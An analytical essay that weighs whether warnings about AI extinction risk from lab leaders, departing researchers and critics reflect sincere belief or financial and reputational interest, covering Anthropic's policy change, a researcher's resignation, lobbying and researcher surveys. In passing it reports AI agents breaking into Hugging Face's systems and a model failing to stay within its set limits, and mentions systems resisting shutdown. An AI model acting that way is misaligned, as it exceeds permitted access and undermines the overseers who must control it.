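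A long-held belief can later come to serve the believer's interests. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asking companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He had registered a new AI company about two weeks earlier, and a pause would have given it time to catch up. His fear of AI was probably sincere, since he had expressed it for nine years, but that doesn't show why he supported this measure at that time.

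The case for Amodei is stronger, because he recommended much the same policy long before he ran a company. In a 2017 interview, while he worked on safety at OpenAI, he worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could learn to cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Critics now call such plans a cartel. But if Hedley remembers correctly, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how the proposal would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money.

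The third answer, that the plot would be foolish, is also somewhat persuasive. After the warnings of September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar were promoting a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had written safety rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* mentions a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. A company that wanted mild rules to hamper its rivals would be taking a large risk by frightening people this much.

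Companies do take foolish risks, however, and this one has not yet hurt Anthropic much with investors. They bought its shares in record amounts ten weeks after one of its own researchers said publicly that the company was gambling with people's lives. The sale doesn't show whether they took the danger as a sign of power or ignored it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies about their fears of extinction. Most of those who spoke had already left. Mowshowitz says this is because the companies discourage current staff from talking, mainly through their culture and sometimes by refusing permission. A company that used fear as marketing would do better to encourage staff to talk. But it might still prefer to leave the subject to its chief executive, who can choose the words and the moment, so the discouragement is moderate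 evidence against the marketing theory.

Alexander's arguments work better against the claim that AI warnings are a deliberate plot than against the claim that they come from motivated reasoning. They also leave out the belief most likely to be motivated, which is an AI company head's belief that AI is extremely dangerous and that their own company should therefore build it before somebody worse does. This belief is comfortable because it lets them take the danger seriously while continuing to earn a fortune from AI. Listeners have more reason to distrust the conclusion that the company should build AI than the warning that AI is dangerous. People with nothing to gain from AI also give the warning, but the leading companies benefit most from the idea that they must stay in the lead.

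### Pauses and a broken promise

A company's actions when safety costs it money are better evidence of its motives than its written statements. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

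Shelving a finished product is expensive, so OpenAI probably believed that this model was dangerous in some way. But a company with no fear of extinction might have done the same. Car makers recall cars with faulty brakes because crashes lead to lawsuits, and an AI agent that breaks into other people's computers could lead to lawsuits too. These decisions are therefore good evidence that OpenAI worries about harm in the near future, but much weaker evidence that its leaders expect AI to threaten everyone.

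In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which had promised to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that, under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise was valuable because it would have applied when keeping it was most expensive. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But the same argument supports the most profitable course, and Anthropic accepted it nine months before it sold shares to the public.

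On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This resembles the promise that his company had just dropped, and he gave up nothing by making it. The Korea Times reports that Anthropic has committed to spending nearly $900 billion on computing. A long pause would therefore be very expensive, and choosing one would be a much more convincing signal than any statement so far.

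### What Jacob Coxon gave up

Motives are easier to judge in employees who resign than in companies, because one person makes the decision and bears the loss. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and images. In posts on X, he wrote that people in the industry "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

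Coxon left Anthropic after four months, but its employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. In an interview that Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios, he said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Whatever the sum was, he could have kept it by waiting two more months, until shortly before the shares began trading. Someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to leave so early.

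He kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him about them in November, he answered, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Giving the shares away would have looked better, and his answer is a fair reason not to treat him as a saint, but keeping them does not make his warning more suspect. If he persuades governments to restrict AI companies, his shares will probably lose value, so he has a financial reason to keep quiet. The shares would give him a reason to speak only if frightening people makes OpenAI more valuable, which is the point in dispute.

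Coxon kept the money, so he evidently thinks he has a reasonable chance of living to spend it. Harold Camping's followers, by contrast, refused almost any payment due after their Judgment Day. Keeping the money is consistent with Coxon's written claim that AI *could* kill everyone.

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that the former employee read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and worried about AI that could exceed human abilities, so his fear predated his salary. He nevertheless spent three years making models more capable, and stayed in that work when a friend urged him to leave it. He told the newspaper he had assumed that governments would slow development if they ever needed to. For most of his career, then, his beliefs didn't conflict with his income, and his resignation is the main evidence that he would act on those beliefs when they did.

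Resigning made him famous, and his posts received more than 170 million views. But few people had heard of him before, and he said the response surprised him. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure might lead it to do. Someone inventing a scandal would probably have described a worse one. In November he said he was not sure he had been right to leave, and that he might go back.

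Colleagues supported the central claim. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the risk at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Joe Benton, once Coxon's teammate at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had left Anthropic's safety team for METR about two weeks earlier and gave a similar warning.

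Such support is strong evidence that people who build AI are afraid of it, because they know whether they are afraid and Hubinger's statement embarrassed his employer. It is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. Hubinger, Benton and Coxon all worked at the same company and knew the same arguments, so listeners should not treat their views as three independent conclusions.

### The report about a communications firm

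Some of Coxon's critics called him a plant meant to frighten lawmakers into regulating AI. The Washington Post wrote that they had little evidence for this. In *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, the blogger Althouse (2026) objected that "little" evidence still meant some, and that Coxon's denial was oddly narrow. He had told the Post that he did not work with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it.

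Later that month several outlets reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had helped him. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) presented this as proof that he had lied, and Wilcox repeated the story after Anthropic's listing. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* gave a calmer summary. All three accounts trace back to a single investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication about technology and politics. Its founder, Mike Solana, has worked for Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

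Pirate Wires had an email from 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. Two people it did not name said the firm was actively working with him. On the same day, the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon replied, "Not at all."

If the report is accurate, that answer was misleading at best. His narrower statement to the Post could still be true, because the email dates from after the announcement. Coxon also told the Post he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread his post. In his interview for the profile, he said he decided on his own to leave and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice.

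Most awkwardly, the firm had reportedly booked interviews for Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, somebody must have told the firm about the announcement beforehand. It could have been one of the people Coxon had asked for advice, since the firm works with the institute and represents its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. But the firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, who is known for criticising AI companies over present-day harms, so a connection to the firm does not prove that someone is part of a campaign about extinction.

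A sincere person who believes that millions of people need to hear a warning has good reason to accept a publicist's help. If half of sincere whistleblowers and 95% of plants would use a publicist, a reader who had thought there was a 5% chance that Coxon was a plant should raise it to about 9%. The misleading answer on television is a further reason to check what he says about himself. Neither the publicist nor the answer bears on Hubinger's estimate or on what AI systems can do, and as Asianet Newsable points out, the investigation did not challenge Coxon's claims about risk.

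### What the reassurers have to sell

Nvidia makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI, so a worldwide slowdown would reduce its sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has dismissed the warnings as "made up", according to Dossier, though he also said he admired Coxon's courage. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also argued against a broad slowdown. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and others have asked Congress not to impose blanket restrictions on open-weight models. These models help Nvidia sell chips to customers who don't want to depend on Anthropic or OpenAI.

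These companies' interests overlap, however. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google were among the firms that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the public one. They now profit if Anthropic does well, even when they oppose the rules it wants. Nvidia would probably still lose far more from a slowdown than it could gain from its stake in Anthropic.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio but thinks their fears are misplaced. Alexander mentions in brackets that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. If an early belief helps to clear Amodei of self-interest, it should help to clear LeCun too. LeCun compared AI pessimism to "an apocalyptic religion" in 2023, before he had his own company. He was working for Meta then, so he did have an interest in the industry, but Amodei was also working for an AI company when he gave his 2017 interview.

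Alexander's first argument applies equally to the other side, because people with no AI company to protect or chips to sell also doubt that AI will cause extinction. Gary Marcus has spent years criticising the industry and still rejects Coxon's forecast, and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk by 2100 at 0.38%. If independent support shows that a view is more than a sales pitch, it does so for both views.

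The reassurers have nothing comparable to Coxon's resignation or Kokotajlo's refusal to sign. But someone who thinks AI is safe has no reason to leave a well-paid job building it, so even a completely sincere reassurer would rarely have to choose between this belief and an income. Listeners therefore have less evidence about reassurers' sincerity, which is not evidence that they are dishonest. Nvidia, however, would very probably offer the same reassurance if AI were dangerous, so its reassurance should hardly change a listener's estimate of the risk.

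Governments have interests too. President Trump has rejected the warnings, arguing that America must stay ahead of China, and China has dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Both governments want to lead in AI, so either would find it hard to admit that the race itself was the danger.

### Money in elections

Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, spent $127 million on more than 100 primaries in 2026 and won about 90% of them, according to a Politico count cited by The New Republic. The count covers super PACs aligned with the AI and cryptocurrency industries. It combines spending from both industries, and from groups that want fewer rules and groups that want more. The success rate may also exaggerate their influence, because political groups often support candidates who would have won anyway.

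Earlier figures allow a rough comparison of the two camps' funding. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The ratio is about six to one in favour of lighter regulation, though it compares one group's total with a single gift to another. OpenAI's leaders are on both sides of the argument, since Altman says the industry should slow its pace while Brockman has funded opponents of new rules.

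We can infer from these sums what the donors want, but not whether they believe what they say. The $127 million is less than a hundredth of 1% of Anthropic's value at its listing. If a law could change the company's value by even 1%, spending that amount to support or defeat the law would make financial sense whether or not AI was dangerous.

### Making a living from warnings

Many people who warn about AI have no product to sell. Weiss-Blatt thinks this makes them worse than Altman, because "AI panic is their product". In her 2023 article, she points to Yudkowsky and to Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and lectured on how AI could wipe out humanity. She also reports that Musk's foundation provided €3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's €4 million budget for 2021.

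Some donors have also invested in AI companies. Wilcox points out that Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was an early investor in Anthropic and helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed reporters in newsrooms such as The Guardian. Jaan Tallinn, another funder of work on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Newspapers should tell readers about such links. But some organisations that such donors support want governments to stop companies like Anthropic from building superintelligence, which would be unlikely to increase the value of the donors' shares.

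Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in it, gives a fuller account of the incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Besides the hope of attracting investors and burdening competitors, he mentions the attention that frightening statements bring and the chance to play the saviour, as when a politician promises to protect voters or an entrepreneur sells services that help companies comply with new rules. Ng also describes how a sincere person might gradually become an alarmist. Someone receives praise for a mild statement about the dangers of AI, so they make the next one a little stronger. After a few rounds, they feel bound to stay consistent with what they have already said.

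This is a plausible description of motivated reasoning, but Ng bases it on people he has observed, and nobody seems to have measured how common it is. If attention generally pushed people who warn about AI towards more extreme claims, their forecasts should get more alarming as they become better known. But the members of the AI Futures Project lengthened their timelines in 2025, the year they became famous. Altman spoke of existential risk in 2023, but by April 2026 Olson thought such talk had gone out of fashion among AI executives, who had moved on to jobs and cybersecurity.

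Ng warns against relying too much on his list. He writes that an individual's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do. He also says his sympathies are with AI developers and open-source software. Readers might add that his businesses benefit when people are eager to use AI.

Grants can distort the balance of opinion in a field even if they never change anyone's mind. In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers studying extinction from AI, 50 conclude after a few years that the danger is serious and 50 conclude that it is not. If 40 of the unworried researchers then move to another subject, 60 people will remain, of whom 50 (83%) are worried. A journalist who asks these specialists will hear something close to a consensus, although the people who studied the question were evenly split.

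The same process works in reverse inside AI companies. Coxon left because he was afraid, and Mowshowitz quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Each such departure leaves the remaining staff a little less worried on average. Surveys of either group are therefore likely to reflect who stayed as well as what the evidence shows.

### Disagreement that money does not explain

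The survey that Alexander cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts, reached beyond both groups to 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. A conspiracy among a few companies can't easily explain why so many researchers hold these views.

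The number may be too high, though, because worried researchers may be more willing to answer. The organisers tried to limit this problem by saying little about the survey's content in advance. In the 2023 edition of the survey, about 15% of the people contacted replied. If only 35% of all AI researchers saw a 10% risk, and 22% of them replied but only 11% of the others did, the overall response rate would be about 15%, and 52% of the replies would come from worried researchers. Even with a bias this large, the true figure would still be about a third of the field.

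In the 2023 edition, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. People whose answers vary this much probably don't have a firm estimate in mind. "Disempowerment" could also include a future in which people survive but are no longer in control, so the figures don't measure how many researchers expect everyone to die.

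Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests where some of the disagreement comes from. Field found that the experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that a capable system will seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its final goal. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

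Warners may conclude from this that people become worried once they understand the arguments. But people who are already worried may also read more about the subject, while others lose interest after hearing a summary they find silly. Field's survey was small and asked people only once, so it can't separate these explanations. Still, it shows how two honest experts could watch the same agents break into Hugging Face and disagree about what it meant. An expert who thinks of AI as a tool would see a badly designed test, while one who thinks of it as an agent would see an early attempt to escape control.

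Temperament may matter as well. In the 2022 extinction tournament, people who gave one cause a higher chance of wiping out humanity tended to give higher chances to unrelated causes too. If some people simply expect the worst, part of their fear of AI comes from that tendency rather than from anything about AI. Calm people's low estimates may likewise come from a general habit of expecting things to work out.

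A shared belief could produce the same pattern without any bias. Someone who thinks governments handle emergencies badly has good reason to worry more about pandemics, nuclear war and AI. That belief should make much less difference to estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth, which astronomers have measured. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 10% and thinks large asteroid impacts are ten times as frequent as astronomers estimate. A listener would have some reason to suspect that the 10% is also too high. If the forecaster agrees with the astronomers about asteroids, a gloomy temperament becomes a less likely explanation, and the listener has to look at the argument about AI.
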